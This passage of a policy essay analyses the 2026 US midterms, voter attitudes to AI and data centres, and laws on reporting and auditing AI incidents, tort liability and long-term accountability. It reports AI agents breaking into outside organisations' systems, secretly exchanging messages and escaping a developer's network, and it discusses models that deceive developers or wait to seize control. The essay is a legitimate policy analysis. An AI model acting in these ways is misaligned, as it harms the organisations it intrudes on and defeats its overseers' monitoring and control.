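Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that count. It later lost one of them, the Mississippi Senate race, which Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* lists among the Democratic wins.

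Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not mean that it spent its money better. Suppose a network's money has no effect. If it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who have an even chance, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win. If it backs 17 candidates in even races, it can expect eight or nine to win.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The networks had spent far more on primaries, including over $21 million on Bores's. A primary in a safe seat can be a real contest, but Bores lost his even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

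Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI, so voters would not have learned much about it from them.

### What voters said about AI

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it. News organizations paraphrased the question slightly differently, and CBS wrote of AI "doing more harm than good". Cato's figures for individual states were lower, at 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi.

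The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported that NBC planned to interview voters at more than 450 polling places in 15 states with competitive Senate races. Including phone and online interviews, NBC expected a national sample of over 75,000. The encyclopedia entry *2026 United States elections* reports that NBC, CBS, CNN, ABC, Fox and the Associated Press had agreed to share one survey, so similar results from these outlets do not confirm each other.

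The question also does not distinguish between kinds of harm. Someone worried about her electricity bill and someone worried about human extinction would both have answered that AI does more harm.

It is also unclear how much the issue mattered to voters. In the exit polls, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Sunnucks. But Cato cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% called them the most important issue, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of 11, ahead of only climate change. These results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. AI was not among the six choices in the exit poll's question about the country's top issue.

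If 1% of voters had chosen on AI alone, and all of them had switched from the Republicans to the Democrats, the gap between the parties would have changed by two points. That could decide a close race, but it would explain only a small part of the national popular-vote margin, which Common Dreams' *A Massive Test Awaits the Progressive Left* described as the widest in 50 years. AI could also have tipped some voters who cared more about other things, so its total effect could have been larger than two points.

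The best evidence on which harms people cared about comes from an August survey of 1,000 American adults, which the researchers described after the election in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 65% of respondents opposed data centres in their communities, and asked people to explain their views in their own words.

- 28% mentioned damage to the environment, such as the loss of water.
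- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise.
- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

A question about data centres tends to draw answers about local costs, so the survey can't show how many people were worried about lost jobs, break-ins or a catastrophe. The 13% probably include some people with these worries. One respondent wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone used it on a massive scale.

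### Punishment or a national swing

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, argued that voters punished the tech industry's allies. In Ohio and Texas, Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa campaigned against data centres and beat Republican incumbents. Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

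These results are striking, but Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up. Common Dreams reports that every group of voters except white evangelicals shifted substantially towards them. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, according to the Associated Press version of the exit poll, summarized in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Pew Research Center (2026) had found almost the same share, 42% of registered voters, between 6 and 12 July, before anyone outside Hugging Face knew about the attack.

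The Democrats' lead in the polls hardly moved when the news came out. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found a six-point lead in early May in its *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026) and again at the start of July. In its poll of 6 and 7 August, after both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to break-ins, the lead was seven points. Each poll surveyed 1,500 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points on the lead, so the polls could have missed a modest effect. They were also too early to capture any reaction to the Medicare case, but they rule out a large response to the first disclosures.

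If voters were punishing the industry's allies, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. But according to a tally Stan cites, most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever network had backed them. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, held a hotly contested seat in Florida. Party seems to have mattered much more than the source of the money, though few voters can have known who was paying for the advertisements.

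The August survey offers the best statistical evidence for the other side. People who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This does not show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first. A voter angry with Trump over prices may have turned against data centres because he was promoting them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

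The campaign group Climate Power said its own exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But voters who already support a party tend to prefer it on most issues, so the figure does not show that anyone changed their vote.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

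Researchers could compare how the vote changed between 2024 and 2026 in neighbourhoods near a data centre and in similar neighbourhoods farther away. If voters punished the Republicans over data centres, the swing against them should be larger near the data centres. A general reaction against Trump would produce roughly the same swing in both groups of neighbourhoods. They should repeat the comparison for elections before data centres became controversial, because the shark study showed how easily an ordinary local difference can look like a political effect.

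Aronoff (2026) cites New Jersey's second congressional district in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* as a case where they did. The district includes Atlantic and Cape May, two of the four beach counties in the shark study, and the evidence has much the same problem. Because most of the country moved the same way that year, one surprising result in one district can't show what caused it.

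Candidates' positions could provide a second test. Many Republicans distanced themselves from unrestricted data-centre construction as the election approached. If supporting it lost votes, these candidates should have done better than Republicans in similar districts who kept supporting it. The comparison would need to use polls from before they changed position, because the candidates in most trouble had the most reason to change.

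Neither test would show whether the break-ins mattered, because they did not affect any particular American neighbourhood. To find out, researchers would need to have interviewed the same people before and after the disclosures and asked whether they had heard about them.

### Local costs and remote catastrophes

The data-centre votes fit the idea that people respond more to visible, local and repeated harms than to remote catastrophes. Neighbours notice a noisy building, and electricity bills arrive every month. A voter may hear of a break-in at a company she has never used, but she sees no effect on her own life.

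Yet this was not a fair test, because none of these measures was about catastrophic risk. Candidates who raised that risk usually raised other issues too. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. Jon Ossoff, who won easily in Georgia, mentioned the risk of human extinction in a victory speech that also attacked tech billionaires. Researchers could run a better test by describing to voters hypothetical candidates who differ only in whether they promise to restrict data centres or to make developers prove their systems safe. Even that might exaggerate the effect, since survey respondents favour disaster prevention much more than election results suggest voters do.

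Many of the people who voted to restrict data centres did not yet live near one. They were preventing a harm, which voters are thought to be bad at. They could do this because towns that already had data centres gave them bills and noise to judge by. If an AI catastrophe affected the whole world, voters would have no earlier example elsewhere to learn from.

### Why a voter might ignore the risk

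In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters may have good reason to remain ignorant about politics, because studying an issue takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. The argument seems especially strong for AI risk, because the subject is technical and experts disagree about it.

Suppose electing the safer candidate would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, and a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Her vote reduces her own risk by one in a billion. If she values her life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a well-informed vote is worth about one cent to her, less than almost anything else she could do with the evening.

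The economist Bryan Caplan took this further in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), arguing that a voter can believe whatever feels best because a mistaken political belief does her almost no harm. She might dismiss the danger because it sounds like science fiction, or fear it because she dislikes the people who run AI companies. On this view, even the two-thirds who expect AI to do more harm than good may not have thought about it much.

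If she cares about other people, the same vote would save about a third of a life on average across 340 million Americans. That would justify many evenings of study if studying were sure to lead her to the safer candidate. If it only raised her chance of picking that candidate from 50% to 60%, the benefit would fall to about a thirtieth of a life. That could still be worth an evening, though she might reasonably doubt that one evening would improve her judgment even that much.

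People who live near a data centre learn what it does to the water supply in the course of ordinary life, without having to study it. Fiorina made the same point about recessions and crime, and it helps explain why data centres became an election issue so quickly. To judge how well a government had prepared for an AI catastrophe, voters would have to rely on parties, journalists or campaign groups to study the question for them. The two networks with the most money to do so chose to advertise about other subjects.

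### The lesson politicians took

An election can change how politicians behave even if they misunderstand why they lost. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on AI more than they feared the industry's money. Signs of this appeared before the vote. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected, and the Florida Republican Byron Donalds, whom the network had spent over $2 million to support, endorsed state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

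But a politician who wants to look tough on AI can oppose data centres, which is easier than working out how to prevent a catastrophe and more popular with people who live near them. Developers can then build abroad. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. An AI agent running there could break into the same computers as one running in Ohio.

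## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported and audited

American voters could find out about the AI break-ins of 2026 because Hugging Face had kept good logs and the developers eventually chose to disclose them. A law could require such disclosures, which would give voters a record to judge even when nothing terrible had happened. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful AI models report certain incidents. The United States has no such federal law, as the California governor's office complained in a September statement carried in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

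### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires their developers to report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
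- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone.
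- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to make the model behave that way.

Only the fourth kind can be a near miss, because the others require actual harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definitions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

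The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These are malfunctions that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these developers, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives them two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

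| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" (2–15 days under the code) |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
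| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028 | Anonymous yearly summary and edited audit reports from 2028 | No routine publication of incident reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
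| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois rule makes it harder for a company to spend weeks confirming the facts before reporting an incident.

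### The Medicare break-in under each law

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a good test of these laws because the victim did not notice it. OpenAI found it around 11 August and reported it on 10 September.

None of the three state laws would have required a report, even if all had been in force. Nobody was hurt, the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU's AI Act also seems unlikely to have required one, because the loss of some non-public files is hard to describe as serious harm and the Act exempts much of the testing developers do before a model goes on the market.

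If the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York and Illinois by 14 August and to California by 26 August. Meeting the 14 August deadline would have cut the delay from 83 days to 56, but nearly all of those 56 days passed before OpenAI had found anything to report.

American voters would still have learned nothing from the report before the midterms, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public gets only an anonymized summary, and the first is not due until January 2027. That summary could truthfully list no critical safety incidents for 2026.

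The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is probably right that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, but goes too far in saying that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A lawyer could argue that agents that secretly exchanged messages and broke out of OpenAI's network met the fourth definition, but would also have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

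### How near misses dropped out

New York originally passed a much wider definition. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical controls among the covered events. The Hugging Face attack would very probably have qualified. In March 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced this definition with one close to California's.

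California also scaled back its bill to meet opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because AI agents often do small things that nobody asked for, and a state office that received a report of each one would struggle to find the important ones. But a rule could cover every case in which a model gets into an outside organization's systems without permission. That would have included all four known break-ins without including every odd action by an agent.

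In November an expert panel appointed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that from 7 December legislators could propose bills based on the panel's work. The panel did not decide how much the public should see.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for the retired bombs at Goldsboro, since an incident report may describe a weakness that other attackers could still use. Officials can act on confidential reports, but voters have to judge those officials without knowing what the reports contained. A state could avoid this by publishing each report once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a fixed period such as 90 days.

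### Incidents that nobody looks for

A company that doesn't search for incidents will have few to report. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they identify incidents and to follow their own plan, but it sets no minimum standard for the search. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

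Employees could be another source of reports. SB 53 protects those who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that this excludes contractors, outside auditors and employees who notice a danger outside their own work. Newsom's panel recommended covering contractors and former employees.

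### What an audit can measure

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as annual compliance audits. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, which may be weak. In early 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 (OpenAI says it complied). Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" as long as it is honest about it.

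If a framework had required staff to trace every security alarm within a day, OpenAI's staff could have traced the June alarm in time and still let the hacking test continue. The auditor would then have found no violation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Auditing whether a company follows its own safety rules is still useful, since a company that ignores them is unlikely to be safe. But nobody has a way to measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, so an auditor can't report that it has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. Voters who read that a developer passed its audit may easily think that someone has measured the danger.

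Auditors also need independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so they will be invited back. Newsom's panel suggested that the state, instead of the companies, could assign auditors.

An experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence that this would help. Ordinarily each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the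 improvement came from random assignment alone. It also depended on rechecking a physical measurement, and a judgment about whether a model is safe is much harder to recheck.

### Reporting mistakes in aviation

Aviation has had a reporting system for near misses since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

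The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started collecting reports in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

- A pilot, controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew describes what went wrong.
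- NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the person for details. They then remove the names and send back the part of the form that identifies the reporter.
- If something needs fixing, such as a misleading chart, they alert whoever can fix it. They also put many of the anonymous reports in a public database.
- If the FAA discovers the violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days. This does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or people whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

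Pilots therefore benefit from reporting, while the AI laws rely mainly on penalties for developers who fail to report. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. They have led to corrections to charts, airport markings and confusingly similar names for navigation points. NASA researchers also used them to help develop crew resource management, which trains junior crew to question a captain who is making a mistake. Nobody can say how many crashes the reporting has prevented, because aircraft, radar and warning systems improved over the same period.

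The system works because small mistakes are frequent. Suppose 10,000 flights a year use a confusing chart, one crew in 1,000 misreads it, and one misreading in 1,000 ends in a crash. That makes about ten misreadings a year but only one crash a century. If a fifth of the crews who misread the chart report it, NASA will receive about two reports a year. An airline that waited for a crash would probably go decades without learning of the problem.

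AI developers also see many small failures, but it is harder to learn from them. The crew that missed the mountain in Virginia had made the same mistake as the crew that hit it, but researchers disagree about whether today's break-ins resemble the failures that would precede a catastrophe. Developers replace their models every few months, so a lesson about one may not apply to the next. Only a few companies can build such models, so a reader could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Individual employees could still report anonymously to a neutral body, as pilots do.

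### Punishing the company that looks hardest

If governments published the number of incidents at each company, the most careful company might look the worst. In late September OpenAI disclosed that the review that uncovered the Medicare break-in had also found its agents behaving unexpectedly on Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI the next week. He was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure may not have prompted the subpoena.

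On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The suit also claims that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open enough, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta can fairly answer that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and that reporting an incident should not excuse it. But other companies may still conclude that searching their old records for incidents would make them more likely to be sued.

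One way to get companies to report incidents is to make hiding them more expensive. Suppose reporting an incident would lose a company $10 million in legal fees and business, and there is a 10% chance that anyone would discover it if the company hid it. The penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $100 million. At the same odds, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would take an average of $100,000 from a company that hid an incident.

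Another remedy is to protect the report, as aviation does. A state could promise not to use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still prosecute using other evidence. Full immunity would be a mistake because a company that could escape all penalties by reporting would have less reason to prevent incidents. The FAA's waiver covers individuals who make honest errors, but it does not cover an airline that knowingly runs dangerous flights.

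Governments could also require every developer to search equally hard for incidents and publish how good its search is. Suppose one developer has 20 break-ins a year and catches 90% of them, while another has 100 and catches 10%. The first reports 18 and the second ten, so the second looks safer. An inspector could plant 50 harmless imitation break-ins in each developer's records without telling the staff who look for them. The first developer would catch about 45 and the second about five. Dividing each developer's reported count by the share of imitations it caught gives about 20 and 100, the true figures.

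This method would overestimate how much a company catches if the imitations were easier to spot than real break-ins, and it would work worst against a model that was good at hiding its actions. It would still be much fairer than a simple count. SB 53 doesn't require developers to measure their detection rates, and its yearly summary won't name the companies, so a Californian who reads it can't tell a careful developer from one that never looked for incidents.

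## Proposals to judge the risk instead of the harm

Reporting and audit laws can reveal a near miss, but they impose little or no penalty on a company for the catastrophe that might have followed. They also give a government no credit for avoiding one. Several scholars have proposed ways to judge people by the risk they took, without waiting for harm to occur.

### Damages for what might have happened

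Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants American courts to charge AI developers for the risks they take. He would use tort law, which lets people sue over most private wrongs other than broken contracts. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explained that ordinary damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying makes companies careful. This fails when a disaster would kill everyone, stop the courts from working or cost more than anyone could pay. Weil said insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover about 1,000 deaths.

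Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. With invented numbers, it would work like this:

- A company releases a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion.
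- Nobody could collect $1 trillion from the company, so ordinary damages give it much too little reason to remove the danger.
- The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, whose victims can sue. If the court adds $10 billion to their damages, the company can expect to pay $1 billion on average (10% of $10 billion).
- The company now gains by spending up to $1 billion to remove the flaw, which is what the risk costs everyone else.

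The damages grow with the size of the possible catastrophe, unlike an incumbent's fear of losing office.

Weil's example in *Your AI Breaks It?* is an AI system running a clinical trial. If it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it might trick or pressure people into taking part, and some might fall ill. That harm would be small compared with the harm a system willing to deceive people could do if it had more power.

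One attraction of the scheme is that the government doesn't have to know which precautions work, because each developer has a reason to find out. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil answers three researchers who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over.

A court would still have to decide how likely the catastrophe had been, and Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. The jury would have to estimate only how dangerous the developers should have thought this system was when they released it, not the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The accident would be some evidence, though Weil warns against reading too much into it. He also thinks large errors by juries are acceptable as long as juries are right on average, because a company choosing its precautions cares about the average.

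That holds only if the company can pay. Suppose half of all juries would award $2 billion and the other half $18 billion, for an average of $10 billion. A company worth $10 billion would pay either $2 billion or $10 billion, an average of $6 billion. Bankruptcy limits what it pays on the high awards, so they no longer make up for the low ones.

The necessary damages also depend on how often the danger gives a warning. For the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, they would be:

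| Chance of a smaller accident that victims can sue over | Damages needed in that case |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0% | No case to bring |

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with defendants who can't pay. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer would want to inspect a developer before selling it a policy, so the developer would pay for the risk before any accident. But today's policies would cover only a tenth of the $100 billion in the third row. Insurers can also collect premiums for years on a risk that would ruin them, as AIG did before 2008.

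The last row is the hardest case for the scheme. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. For example, an AI system that behaved well until it could seize control would give nobody grounds to sue beforehand.

Companies might also prevent smaller accidents without removing the danger, an objection that appears with Weil's reply in the online discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI closed the weakness its agents had used but did not change their tendency to look for one. If a repair like that cut the chance of a smaller accident from 10% to 1% but did not change the chance of catastrophe, the average payment at $10 billion per accident would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

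Weil replies that damages should be heaviest for the kinds of accident that a company can prevent only in ways that also make a catastrophe less likely. A company would then pay little extra if its chatbot gave someone the wrong dose of a medicine, but a lot extra if its system deceived trial volunteers. The rule is sensible, but experts would have another unmeasured quantity to argue about, namely how much preventing each kind of accident reduces the risk of catastrophe.

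American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the attack on Hugging Face had cost the company $10 million, a court could probably have added at most about $90 million, which is less than 1% of the $10 billion in the example.

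### An assembly paid by its successors

Damages would work badly against a reckless government, because taxpayers would pay them. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, the philosopher Tyler John proposes rewarding the decision-makers themselves. A "futures assembly" of 100 to 600 randomly chosen citizens would promote the interests of future generations. Members would serve a single term of three to five years, and about 30 years later another assembly would decide how large a pension bonus they had earned.

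John compares this to retrospective voting, but with a much longer delay and better-informed judges. Assembly members would have experts, archives and about a year to study an earlier assembly's record, so he thinks they would be less likely than voters to blame someone for a shark attack. The rewards are meant to form a chain:

- The assembly of 2030 wants a bonus from the assembly of 2060.
- The assembly of 2060 will get its own bonus from the assembly of 2090, partly for how well it judged the assembly of 2030. It therefore has reason to judge as the assembly of 2090 would want.
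- The assembly of 2030 can foresee this, so it has to consider what people will want in 2090 as well as in 2060. The same reasoning extends to 2120 and beyond.

If everybody knew which assembly would be the last, that assembly would have no successor to reward it for judging fairly, and the incentive could then fail for each earlier assembly in turn, as in Barro's model of politicians in their final term. John suggests choosing final judges who would care about justice without a bonus, as jurors do, or leaving the end date open.

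Later assemblies might also hand out bonuses that nobody had earned, since the money isn't theirs and people like to be generous. In an appendix, the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out when the threat of losing their own bonus would stop them. Suppose members value a dollar due in 30 years at 30 cents, because they are impatient and might die or see the assembly abolished first. Suppose giving someone else a dollar is worth 5 cents to them. An undeserved bonus of $60,000 is then worth $3,000 to the people who award it, so the threat of losing $10,000 from their own bonus is enough to stop them. A penalty of about $1,700 for failing to carry out that threat is enough to make sure the next assembly does so.

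The penalties keep shrinking as long as members value a future dollar of their own more than the pleasure of giving one away. If giving a dollar away were worth 60 cents to them, the penalties would have to double each time, to $120,000 and then $240,000, and the scheme would collapse.

Catastrophes raise a further difficulty, because the later judges will exist only if the gamble succeeded. In John's model, social collapse may end the series of assemblies, but an assembly's decisions don't affect the chance of collapse. An assembly that could influence that chance might reason differently. Suppose a cautious policy would earn each member a bonus of $100,000. A bold one has a 90% chance of bringing great prosperity and a bonus of $150,000, and a 10% chance of destroying civilization. The bold policy pays $135,000 on average, so members who care only about the bonus would choose it, and any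 later assembly would find that it had worked.

The members would lose their bonus in a catastrophe, but that penalty is no larger than if a clerical error had cancelled the payment. Waiting 30 years doesn't solve this, because a policy with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has a 74% chance of avoiding one for that long.

A possible reply is that the later assembly could use ex ante judgment, considering only what its predecessors could have known. In 2060 it would open the archives, find that experts had put the risk at 10%, and refuse the bonus despite the prosperity. John leaves open whether assemblies should judge this way or by results. He thinks ex ante judgment is easier on the people being judged, who can't foresee everything, but harder for the judges, who have to reconstruct what was known. His plan includes independent archivists to record each assembly's deliberations, which would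 help the judges.

The judges should also give the good outcome very little weight, since survival is weak evidence that the risk was low. Outcome bias makes it doubtful that they would do this, especially when judging the people who had made them rich.

Nobody has tried such a scheme. John gives the assembly mostly advisory powers because he thinks governments tend to abolish overly powerful bodies for future generations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, created in 2016, had only advisory powers, but its work still led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

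### Cost-benefit tests

Voters could also judge a government's decisions by what it knew at the time, without waiting 30 years, but they would need a standard to compare those decisions with. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley suggest cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They apply it to a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety.

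- The package would cost less than $400 billion.
- They expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 lives saved on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
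- Treating all the benefits as if they came at the end of the decade, and reducing them by 7% a year for the delay, leaves $646 billion.

The package therefore passes, even though the calculation includes only people in the United States. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point cut in risk is a better estimate. With that figure and more usual values for a life and for the delay, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

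The result depends heavily on the 0.1 points. To make the figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what people now know about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about one in 1,600. It would fall short if the true figure were one in 2,000, and no experiment could distinguish between those two figures.

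Shulman and Thornley admit that politicians have little incentive to propose such measures, because few people know about the risks. A test might still help if a government had to publish the results. An opposition candidate could then point to a precaution that had passed the test and ask why the government hadn't paid for it. American courts have struck down regulations that took too little account of costs and benefits, but it is harder to bring a case about a precaution that nobody proposed. Critics can at least cite the assessment of such risks that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 ordered for Congress.

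### Who checks the estimates

A government that had to publish its risk estimates would have reason to publish low ones, so someone has to check them. One common method scores a forecast by the square of its error, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so a lower score is better. After a year without a catastrophe, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. The lower forecast scores better in every such year, even if the true risk is 1%.

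The method eventually gets the right answer for disasters that people survive, because one disaster cancels the advantage that the lower forecast gains over about 180 quiet years. If a disaster kills everyone, nobody is left to see that the lower forecast did worse. Prediction markets have a similar flaw, since a person who bets on human extinction can never collect. This complicates John's suggestion that futures assemblies might set targets for existential risk "as reported in prediction markets".

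Published estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ widely. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years. They also cite a combined estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which comes to about 32% over 100 years if the annual risk stays constant. The second estimate is higher partly because it includes wars that are not full-scale, but nobody can say how much of the gap this explains.

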